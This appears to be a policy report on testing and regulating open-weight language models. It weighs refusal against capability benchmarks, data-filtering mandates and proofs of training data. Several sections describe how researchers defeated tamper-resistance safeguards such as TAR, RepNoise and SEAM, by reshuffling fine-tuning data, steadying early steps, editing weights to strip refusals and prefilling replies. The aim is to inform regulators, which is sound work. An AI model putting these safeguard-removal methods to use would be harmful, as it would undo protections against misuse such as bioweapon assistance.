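Refusal measures also cover harms for which no capability test would make sense. Nearly any language model can write a racist leaflet or a false news story, so it is more useful to measure whether it will. A broad rule on everyday abuse would need some refusal measure.

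Refusal tests also reveal unintended damage. In *TamperBench*, training on book excerpts made models more willing to answer harmful requests while barely affecting their general ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after this harmless training. A company that adapts a model to its own documents would want to know about such damage, but a virology test would be unlikely to reveal it, because the model would know as much virology as before.

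A refusal score is hard to use at present as a condition for releasing open weights. If a regulator had required the worst score to stay below 0.7, the rule would have blocked all 21 models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters that could give an attacker very little help. A limit of 0.95 would have blocked none of the ordinary 7-to-8-billion-parameter models, though an attacker could strip the refusals from any of them. A limit between the two would have blocked some models and allowed others, but the result would have depended partly on how well the models write.

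### What capability tests are good for

Capability tests suit the harms that worry governments most. A person who wants to make a biological weapon lacks knowledge and skill, and a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the relevant knowledge can't provide either. The tests also allow the release of weak models without safeguards, which is reasonable if those models can't help anyone do serious damage.

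A developer can't pass such a test by training a model to refuse, as long as the testers remove the refusals first, but the score can still be misleading. Dahlgren and Muhamed gave the TAR model an average safety score of 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Random guessing would have got about 25% right. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer. *TamperBench* found that its TAR model left out the answer's letter 22% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Counting those failures as ignorance would reward a developer for breaking the answer format, so testers should investigate any accuracy well below chance before accepting the result.

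Capability scores and refusal scores can't replace each other. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, *TamperBench* found that changes in general capability were largely independent of changes in willingness to give harmful answers. WMDP scores changed along with scores on the general capability tests.

The main drawback of a capability rule is that it covers only subjects that have tests, and realistic tests need experts. Like filtering, it also works badly in cybersecurity, because a strict limit on hacking ability would block the open models most useful for finding and fixing flaws. A regulator could accept a strict limit for biology, where fewer people need the hazardous knowledge, but reject one for software.

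### The gain over models already available

A capability score can also show how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. Let M be the new model and M′ the most dangerous existing open-weight model under the same attacks. Then:

gain = max *h*(*a*(M)) − max *h*(*a*(M′)), over attacks *a* within budget B that leave the model useful

Testers must run the attacks on both models. Suppose the new model scores 47 after tampering, while the existing one scores 40 as released and 45 after tampering. The real gain is 2 points, but a tester who attacked only the new model would report 7.

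OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models it compared with gpt-oss, but it reduced the imbalance in other ways. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks to get written answers from rivals that refused. They also included Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to estimate what that model could do with a web browser. They could not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking in SecureBio's tests because both came out after that analysis was finished. A regulator would constantly face the same problem with new releases and would need to set a cutoff date for choosing the comparison models.

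A refusal score is much less useful for this purpose. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so an attacker can download one today. Souly and colleagues used one of these, Dolphin, in their experiments. A new model that loses its refusals adds to the danger mainly if it can do something those models can't. This is the strongest reason to prefer a capability measure for serious misuse of open weights.

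### What would settle the choice

That preference assumes that people get more help from models that score higher on benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio. Researchers could test this by giving novices different models and safe laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. Ideally, the models would differ in little besides hazardous knowledge, like the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*, though those are too weak for this test. All the models should have their refusals removed, and one group of novices should have only a search engine.

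If people with the higher-scoring models completed more of the tasks, a regulator could set the pass mark near the score where the improvement began. If they did no better, a limit on WMDP-Bio scores would block models without good reason, and the regulator would need harder tests, perhaps of troubleshooting or planning.

A second experiment could measure how much protection refusals give in practice. Researchers would give novices a knowledgeable model with its refusals intact, let them use any free tools they could find, and record how many got useful answers and how long it took. A release rule should give persisting refusals some weight, at least against unskilled attackers, if most novices gave up, but very little if most succeeded within an afternoon. Even if most gave up, the result would not apply to skilled attackers, who can remove the refusals and share the modified copies with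 novices.

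## Whether a passing test result can be trusted

A regulator with a sensible hazard score and a well-chosen pass mark still has to decide whether to trust a passing result, because testers can try only some of the attacks available to someone who downloads the model.

Let T be the attacks the testers tried, and A every attack within the budget that leaves the model useful. With *h* and *a*(M) as before:

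tested maximum = max *h*(*a*(M)), over attacks *a* in T

true maximum = max *h*(*a*(M)), over attacks *a* in A

Every attack that counts in T is also in A, so the tested maximum can't exceed the true one. If the tested maximum reaches the threshold τ, the true maximum does too, and the model has failed. If the tested maximum stays below τ, the true maximum could still reach it. More testing can raise the tested maximum but never lower it, so later tests can overturn a pass but not a fail.

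A safeguard can also pass a test by chance, because fine-tuning usually uses training texts in random order and the order affects the result. If an attack works on one run in five, a tester who runs it once will probably miss it, and a tester who runs it five times will still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while an attacker can keep trying until it works. To be 95% confident that an attack works on fewer than one run in twenty, testers need to see it fail 59 times in a row, and they would still learn nothing about the attacks they didn't try.

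### How TAR trains against attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-documented example of a safeguard whose passing test result later proved weaker than it first appeared.

They began with ordinary unlearning, which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. They then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated attackers. In each round, a program fine-tuned a temporary version of the model for 64 steps and checked at intervals how uncertain it was about the next word of hazardous text. The program then adjusted the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked version more uncertain. Overall, the training minimised:

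λ₁ × (average of *L*ₐ(*a*(M)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × *L*ₖ(M)

*L*ₐ is low when the attacked version is still guessing. *L*ₖ is low when the original model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims, and the team set them to 4 and 1 for biology.

The team hoped that a model trained against 64-step attacks would withstand much longer ones. After tests against 28 attacks, the first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. The final version gives these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 26 attacks that mostly ran for 500 steps. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods, and guessing would score 25% on either test.

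| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR cost the model more than 12 points of general knowledge, but it held up far better than the alternatives on the attacks tested.

One of the team's own experiments shows why the qualifier "on the attacks tested" matters. Some of the 26 attacks trained the model on harmless text and then on hazardous text. When the team left this kind of attack out of the rehearsals, the attack raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. When they included a short version, the score after the full attack was only 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch a weakness once they know about it. It is also a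 warning to regulators, because a test without that attack would have missed a serious weakness in the unpatched model.

### What changed when other people ran the attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR and a second safeguard, Representation Noising (RepNoise). RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise. Its developers had reported that a model trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

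The Princeton and Google researchers ran each attack five times, using the published models and the developers' own code and settings. They changed only the order of the training texts, which they shuffled for each run.

The TAR paper had reported that, of the three attacks that were later rerun, two had no effect and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new runs, the most successful of five attempts at each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the model without a safeguard. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real results that happened to favour the safeguard. For RepNoise too, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard at two of the three learning rates tested (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights).

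Other small changes mattered too.

| What Qi and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Used standard training software in place of the developers' own | Attacks on both safeguards worked more reliably |
| Made the opening steps of the attack gentler | An attack on TAR that sometimes failed now worked consistently |
| Put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers | The first published TAR model scored above 45%, up from about 25%, with no fine-tuning at all |
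| Fine-tuned on harmless text | Both models recovered much of what the safeguards had suppressed |

The researchers arrived at the gentler opening by studying how TAR worked. When an attacker began fine-tuning a TAR model, the first few steps made very large adjustments, which seem to have ruined the model before it could learn anything. Once the researchers steadied those steps, the attack went smoothly. TAR had apparently made the start of fine-tuning unstable without removing the knowledge, and a tester who knew that would know to target those first steps.

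TAR's developers traced the problem with the chat format to biology material that had slipped into the text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data and published a second model without that weakness, which a regulator looking only at the hazard score would have recorded as an improvement. But the new model often gave garbled answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored about 5% on a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 74% for the original Llama model.

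Averaging also made the original results look better than they were. Of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard, 20 were variations on one method using one dataset. Only two used LoRA fine-tuning, which TAR's developers had themselves found broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average of 28% would suggest the safeguard worked, but an attacker who chose either of those two would get a model at 65%.

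Tamirisa and colleagues investigated the shuffling result and found that a bug in a widely used software library had made it ignore the random seeds they set. As a result, the text orders in their tests repeated orders already used in training. With the bug corrected, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order. At 500 steps, resistance held across different orders for nearly all their attacks. In the final version of the paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps.

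A regulator who relied on the developers' first report would have accepted a figure about ten times too high, even though nobody had cheated and the developers had tested their work more thoroughly than most. An outside team that had the weights, the code and a reason to look for problems corrected the figure.

### Claimed resistance and confirmed resistance

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field in March 2026. Papers proposing a defence often report that it resists harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by people who didn't build the safeguard, the best result Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

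That comparison mixes steps with examples, which exaggerates the gap, because a single step usually processes a batch of examples. Most of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues tried used 64 examples per step, and at that batch size 10,000 examples take only about 156 steps. Some of the large claims may be compatible with the smaller confirmed figure. But TAR's claim of 5,000 was in steps, and that figure still dropped to hundreds. A rule that set its attack budget in examples without fixing the batch size could cause the same confusion.

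The figure of several hundred steps applies to safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Models trained on filtered data have withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in *Deep Ignorance* the same team trained and attacked the models, so the result is not independent. It is more credible than TAR's was, because training the models on Wikipedia did not restore the missing knowledge, but a regulator should still want another team to attack them.

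Research on image recognition gives little reason to expect developers' claims to become reliable on their own. For a decade, researchers have published, often at leading conferences, defences against images altered to fool a classifier. Qi and colleagues note that others have repeatedly broken these defences by slightly changing the attack, and still regularly do.

### Attacks that need no training

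TAR and similar safeguards assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals may not need to, because the model already has the knowledge they want. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used two known methods that involve no training. One edits the weights to weaken refusals, and the other supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

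These methods raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from, in most cases, below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Editing the weights did most of the work. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results across three sets of harmful requests were:

| Safeguard | Answered before the attack | Answered after the weights were edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
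| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

SEAM did barely better than ordinary refusal training. TAR did better, though it answered 29% of one set before any attack. The edited models also stayed useful. On a general-knowledge test, the SEAM model's score fell from 63% to 61.5% and the TAR model's rose by one point.

There are two reasons to treat the higher figures with caution. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. With a single version picked in advance, the SEAM model answered 58% of one set of requests, 84% of another and 8% of the third. They also trained their own copies of TAR, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, so the developers' version might have held up better. Neither point shows that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, who can try 96 versions as easily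 as the researchers did.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reached the same conclusion with different models. A regulator that relies only on fine-tuning tests could find that a safeguard survived 500 steps, even though an attack that needs less compute would have removed it before the first step. The finding matters less for data filtering, since an attack that adds no information can only bring out knowledge already in the model.

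In reply, Kuo and colleagues proposed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a model with 1 billion parameters, ART cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it cut the rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. These results are progress, but a model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests after an attack that takes little compute would fail any serious test of refusals. ART also made the smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

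### How long a pass stays valid

A test covers only the attacks known when it is run, at the prices of that time. Copies of the model will still be around when attackers have better methods and cheaper computing, so a regulator has to consider how long the protection needs to last.

Suppose it wants to stop an attacker with $10,000 from undoing a safeguard at any time in the next three years. If the cost of the attack falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cost today must be at least:

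*C* = $10,000 × *r*³

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year. If attackers benefit only from cheaper hardware, *r* is 1.4, and if they also benefit fully from better algorithms, *r* is 1.4 × 3, or 4.2.

The most resistant safeguard so far is the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, on models with about 7 billion parameters. One rough estimate puts the computing for its 10,000-step attack at $200, about double the figure that Maiwald and colleagues gave. Taking $200 as the cost of undoing the safeguard:

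| Yearly fall in cost | Cost to undo needed today | Compared with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | About $27,000 | 137 times as much |
| 4.2 times | About $740,000 | 3,700 times as much |

Some of the assumptions make the safeguard look weaker than it is. The $200 leaves out the cost of finding suitable hazardous texts. It is also the price of an attack that the filtered models largely withstood, so fully undoing the filter may cost more. The comparison further assumes that a model that regains its benchmark score can cause harm again.

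The faster rate of decline is doubtful too. Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress is about training models to a given level, but someone who downloads a model starts from fixed weights and benefits only if fine-tuning itself becomes more efficient. The 4.2 figure better fits an attacker who ignores the published model and trains an unfiltered one.

The cost of training an equivalent model limits the cost any safeguard can impose on an attacker, since nobody will pay more to repair a model than to build an equivalent. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion. If the attack cost $200, the training would cost about $360,000, so no safeguard on that model could impose the $740,000 cost in the table. The limit is higher for larger models, but it falls over time. At the faster rate, the estimated $4.2 million cost of training gpt-oss-120b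 would drop to $10,000 in a little over four years. With hardware improvements alone, it would take about 18 years.

Model size could change the picture more than any other assumption. Suppose the cost of undoing a safeguard grows as a power *k* of the number of parameters, N:

*C*(N) = $200 × (N / 7 billion)ᵏ

A model with 700 billion parameters meets the lower target of $27,000 only if *k* is at least 1.07, and the higher target only if *k* is at least 1.78. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the thresholds are 2.1 and 3.6. No one has measured *k* for filtered language models this large, but the costs that Maiwald and colleagues reported for protein models imply a value between about 1.15 and 1.46. If language models behaved the same way, a filtered 700-billion-parameter model would meet the lower target but miss the higher one, and a 70-billion-parameter model would miss both. This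 estimate extrapolates far from models of at most 3 billion parameters, trained on a different kind of data. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could make them cheaper to restore than the formula implies.

The same arithmetic can set the budget for a test. A regulator worried about an attacker who has $10,000 to spend three years from now should have testers spend at least $27,000 today, because $10,000 will then buy what $27,000 buys now. When OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, it assumed a seven-figure computing budget, which is well above $27,000.

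But the formula describes a gradual fall in price, while new attacks appear suddenly. TAR lost most of its claimed resistance when someone shuffled the data, which cost nothing, so no allowance for falling prices would have covered it.

### Making the tests harder to pass by luck

Supporters of performance tests can reply that the TAR case strengthens their argument. A weak test produced the wrong result, a stronger one corrected it, and the developers changed their claim within months. On this view, regulators should require the stronger kind of test from the start.

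Part of the testing can be automated. *TamperBench*'s search for the most damaging attack settings would probably have exposed TAR's sensitivity to them. But such a search covers only the types of attack on its list. Qi and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular safeguard after working out how it operates. These attacks depend on skill and are hard to standardise, so two competent teams may reach different verdicts on the same model. A regulator has to either accept this inconsistency or rely on a fixed list of tests.

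Outside testers help because they have no stake in the safeguard and bring different habits and software. To test it before release, they need the weights, the training code and enough time, and developers may resist providing any of these.

A regulator can also require a safety margin, but with TAR, a margin on the attack budget would have worked much better than one on the score. The score margin would have been useless because rerunning the attacks raised the WMDP-Bio score from around 25% to above 60% in some cases. To allow for that jump, the pass mark would have to be 35 points below the danger level, which is lower than the score for guessing. With a budget margin that required a safeguard to survive 1,000 steps before its developer could claim 500, repeated runs at 1,000 would have revealed the unstable results.

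Testers can also record when a safeguard fails, which a single score at the end of an attack does not show. Let *hₜ* be the hazard score after *t* steps. The failure point of an attack is then:

*t** = the smallest *t* at which *hₜ* ≥ τ

A regulator can use the lowest *t** across all the attacks to see how close the model came to failing. If the budget is 500 steps, a safeguard that fails at step 520 and one that still holds at step 5,000 both pass, but only the second leaves much room for error.

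Dahlgren and Muhamed tested models at intervals during an attack and found that the models don't decline steadily and sometimes recover for a while. A test at the end alone could therefore miss a dangerous version from the middle, and an attacker can save the weights at any step and keep the most dangerous ones. Some of the apparent recoveries may be noise, because each check used 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way. A regulator using this method would want more questions, and more frequent checks near the threshold.

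### What would make a pass credible

Qi and colleagues suggest the ratings for household safes as a template for honest claims about safeguards. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is a specific test result rather than a general claim of security, so a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is enough. A safeguard's label could similarly list the attacks tested, the budget, the number of runs and the date. The comparison doesn't hold for the time available to an attacker, because a burglar has to leave before somebody comes home, whereas a person with a downloaded model can work on it for years.

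A passing result is most convincing when the model stays below the danger level even after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI reported for gpt-oss, because the result then doesn't depend on a safeguard. The test still gives only a lower bound on the model's dangerous capability, but the model's general ability limits how far the true level can exceed that bound. The most capable models are becoming too capable to pass this way, so their developers will increasingly have to show that the safeguard itself works.

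For those models, a regulator should first check whether fine-tuning on harmless text raises the hazard score. If it does, the knowledge was in the model all along, and the regulator should assume that some attack will bring it out. TAR, RepNoise and circuit breaking all failed this check, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed it. The check takes little compute, needs no hazardous data, and gives some evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

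The regulator should then look at how the highest score rose as testers tried more attacks. Suppose the first ten attacks reached a score of 38, the next ten raised it to 41, and twenty more raised it only to 41.5. The flattening suggests that more attacks of the same kinds would add little. If the last few attacks were still adding several points each, the testers stopped too soon. The evidence is much stronger when separate teams attack through prompts, activations and weights, and each team's highest score levels off below the threshold. The report should list every run, including unsuccessful attacks, because the worst result from five hundred runs is stronger evidence than the worst from five.

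None of this can show how a safeguard will hold up against several years of attacks by strangers. A developer can't release a dangerous model to find out, but it could release a harmless one. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and a developer could likewise publish a model with medical knowledge filtered out and pay anyone who cheaply restores it. If nobody succeeded within a year or two, a regulator would have much better grounds for trusting a passing result when a developer used the same filtering method on hazardous biology.

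## Whether a required practice can be checked

Because a passing test result is so hard to trust, a regulator might prefer to check what the developer did. That is usually easier for inspectors, but filtering training data is harder to check than installing a valve. Filtering happens long before release, only the developer has the files, and the published weights have no visible sign of it. An inspector would need four things to confirm that it was done.

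| What the inspector needs | What it would establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The training corpus, or random samples of it | Whether hazardous text remains | Its size and commercial secrecy |
| The filter's definition and threshold | What the developer counted as hazardous | One filter can remove very different amounts |
| The filter's miss rate | How much hazardous text got through | Experts have to agree on which documents are hazardous |
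| Proof that this corpus trained this model | That the records describe the published weights | No mature method exists |

Part of checking a data-filtering requirement is cheap and easy. An inspector with the original corpus could rerun the filter and see whether it removes what the developer's log lists, which would catch a developer who never ran the filter. The filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, filtering a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost about $100,000.

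The log is of little use without the threshold, the score at which the filter removes data. Rathi and Radford could remove anywhere from 3% to 50% of their training tokens by changing the threshold of a single classifier. A rule that named the classifier but not the threshold would let the developer decide how much to filter.

The miss rate is harder to measure. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, though only 44% of those it flags are hazardous. The whole pipeline may miss more than 2%, because the keyword search clears most documents before they reach the classifier. These figures also depend on the reference labels. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels 11% of the time, and those labels, produced partly by another model, also contained errors.

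### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million are hazardous. The table compares a filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents with one that catches 90%. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

| | 99% filter | 90% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents left | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the filtered corpus | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
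| Chance that an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents finds none | 90% | 37% |
| Expected misses on 1,000 documents already known to be hazardous | 10 | 100 |

An inspector who reads random samples can barely tell the two filters apart. The inspector would have to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one that the better filter missed. Running the filter on known hazardous documents works far better, but only if they resemble the hazardous documents in the corpus. For example, a test set of English virology abstracts would not show whether the filter catches Russian laboratory manuals.

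A model learns from the hazardous documents a filter misses, so the number left matters more than the percentage removed. A filter that removes 99% of hazardous documents would leave 10,000 if the corpus contained 1 million of them, and 100,000 if it contained 10 million. The content of the remaining documents matters too, since a model may learn less from 10,000 news stories about an outbreak than from 50 detailed protocols.

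Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in a small model with 64 million parameters. They tried to keep it from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish stories from a training set of simple stories in English and Spanish. When they deliberately left in even a few, the model's Spanish improved quickly. A 99% filter, which left about 7 million Spanish tokens, did noticeably worse than a perfect one.

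The second experiment is more reassuring, because it found that stray biology in the training data saved an attacker only about 8% of the work. One model was trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Another was trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well, since stray biology is likely to appear in them. An attacker needed 85 million tokens of biology text to restore the first model's knowledge of biology and 92 million to restore the second's.

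Small errors may matter most when a filter is already good. Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of their filter's labels and found that the first few mistakes weakened it a great deal and later ones less. A regulator would therefore need the most precise figures for the best filters, whose misses are rarest and hardest to count. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so the filter removes more, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge.

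Very little text may also be enough to restore what a filter removed. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. If each of the 10,000 missed documents in the invented example had 1,000 tokens, together they would contain 100 times as much text. This comparison overstates the danger of the missed documents, because they are spread throughout the training data, whereas an attacker trains the model on concentrated text at the end. Some of the improvement probably also came from learning the style of journal articles.

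Nobody has established a safe miss rate for a frontier model. Shilov and colleagues suspect that larger models need more accurate filters, citing research in which the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The analogy is loose because attackers write malicious documents to have an effect, while filters miss documents by accident. But if it holds, a miss rate that was acceptable for a 7-billion-parameter model could be too high for one a hundred times larger.

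### Proving which data trained the model

An inspector could find a perfectly clean corpus and still not know whether the developer had used it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the missing evidence a proof of training data, meaning a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then checks them in several ways:

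- **Recent memory.** For a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable new text. The verifier looks for this effect at each checkpoint, using about 1% of the data.
- **Data order.** The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character would scramble the order, so the developer can't later invent a cleaner dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
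- **Retraining.** The verifier reruns some stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

The data-order check guards against forged training records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a developer could construct a second record ending in the same weights, there would be evidence both that the model was trained on certain examples and that it wasn't.

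Checking memory and order adds about 1.3% to the computing used for training, or some $55,000 for gpt-oss-120b on the earlier estimate of $4.2 million. Retraining costs much more. Repeating two of 18 equal stretches of the run would cost about $470,000, and if the verifier chose them at random, a developer who had tampered with just one stretch would have an eight-in-nine chance of escaping detection. The verifier can narrow the search for large additions, because they make the weights move unusually far between checkpoints.

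Choi and colleagues designed these checks to catch large lies. In one experiment they secretly added code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch. The memory check missed it, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about, but retraining revealed it. They acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few stretches would escape detection. The 10,000 documents in the invented example are 0.001% of the corpus. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. They tried it only on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

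Checking compliance with a filtering rule requires verifying that a model did not train on the excluded data, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the possibility that a developer might train on a private dataset first and on the approved one afterwards. It adds that developers may not want to reveal their training records for commercial reasons, partly because the records include the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the final weights anyway, but they may still want to protect their data and methods.

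Cryptography could let a developer prove that it followed a required practice without revealing its training data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that the weights were trained on that dataset, and then answers an auditor's questions about both. This would work well for a rule that requires data filtering, since the auditor could ask how many documents score above the filter's threshold without reading any. But according to the survey, such proofs of training are only starting to reach the prototype stage.

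The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the full training of a large language model as impractical for this reason. It cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000-step run that Choi and colleagues used for their main experiments would take more than six months, even though the resulting model has only 124 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies training proofs to fine-tuning, which is a much smaller job, but a filtering mandate mostly concerns what happens before fine-tuning.

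Liang and colleagues reduce the computation required by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model does on it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train the model on that text. Proving the main operations takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method is a useful way to secure a test, but it certifies only a score. It doesn't show how the developer filtered the training data or how the model behaves after an attacker fine-tunes it.

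### Knowledge from other models, languages and formats

Complete records of a filtered web corpus could still miss hazardous knowledge that came from another model. Developers often train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, or use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. If the existing model was trained without filtering, its answers could contain hazardous knowledge without resembling the documents the filter was built to catch. Rathi and Radford cite work in which a model distilled from one that had undergone unlearning performed like a model trained only on harmless data. This suggests that the existing model's knowledge largely determines the new model's.

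The direct evidence that a filtered model can learn biology from another model's text is weak. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on false documents written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet often raised the filtered models' scores, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions, so they may have learned little real biology. Still, a mandate should cover text from other models and require the developer to name those models. A developer that uses somebody else's model may not know how that model's training data was filtered.

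Filters can also miss material in other languages and formats. A keyword list drawn from English papers won't recognise the same procedure in Chinese, and a text classifier can't read a scanned page or a photograph of a laboratory notebook unless software first extracts the words. A model may still learn from all of this material. Casper and colleagues treat extending filtering across languages and media as an open problem. An inspector should therefore ask for separate miss rates for each major language and format, because the overall rate could be 1% even if the rate is 60% in a language that makes up a small part of the corpus.

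### How little developers disclose

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that some frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged success. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues also found that the documentation published with models often left out the amount of data filtered and the computing used for it. They said this made it hard to compare OpenAI's disappointing filter with more successful ones.

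Outsiders have little information for checking the data filtering used for gpt-oss, for example. OpenAI's model card describes it in one sentence, and Wallace and colleagues give only slightly more detail. Neither document gives a threshold, a miss rate or the total amount removed. If the filter failed, a regulator couldn't tell from these documents whether it had missed too much or the developer had deliberately kept too much.

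Research projects have disclosed far more. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, their models and the share of documents each filter removed, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. This was sensible, because publishing them would save an attacker the trouble of collecting them. A regulator would have to inspect those documents in confidence.

The genome model Evo 2 is a rare case in which outsiders can check the practice itself. Its training dataset is public, so anyone can search it for the viruses the developers say they left out. However, Wei and colleagues found useful signals about those viruses in the model's activations before any fine-tuning, so even full verification that the viruses were excluded would not guarantee that the model contains no useful information about them.

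### Testing the model instead

Evo 2 supports the argument that the only sure check is to examine the finished model. If the model contains hazardous virology knowledge, the filter failed, regardless of what was logged. *No Safe Dose* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning image models on entirely safe pictures increased unsafe output in every model tested, including those trained on filtered data. The filtering records would have remained accurate but would not have revealed this increase. The result may not apply to scientific knowledge, since training on Wikipedia didn't restore hazardous biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.

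A regulator who accepts this argument has largely turned the mandate back into a performance test, with the same problems of choosing attacks and trusting a pass. The test also wouldn't prove that the developer had followed the rule. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering and circuit breaking gave similar scores before any fine-tuning, so a regulator can't tell from a low score alone which one a developer used.

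Defenders of mandates can reply that records can be useful without being conclusive. A developer who has to report a filter's miss rate must first measure it, and may discover a bad filter in time to fix it. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who will lie only if the chance of getting caught is low, and occasional retraining could deter such a developer even if it didn't prove that every run was reported honestly. This is a good case for keeping records, though records work better against carelessness than against someone determined to hide a few thousand documents.

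Records also help after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a published model has more virology knowledge than it should, investigators could use the records to trace it to a language the filter missed, a badly set threshold or text from another model. They couldn't recall the weights, but they could stop the developer from repeating the mistake and warn others who use the same filter. The rule has to apply before training starts, because a developer can't go back and fix the data order of a finished run, and may not have kept the checkpoints or the documents it removed.

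## How each kind of rule can be gamed

A developer can often get round a safeguard rule without hiding documents or forging records, by doing exactly what the rule rewards and no more. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. The usual wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

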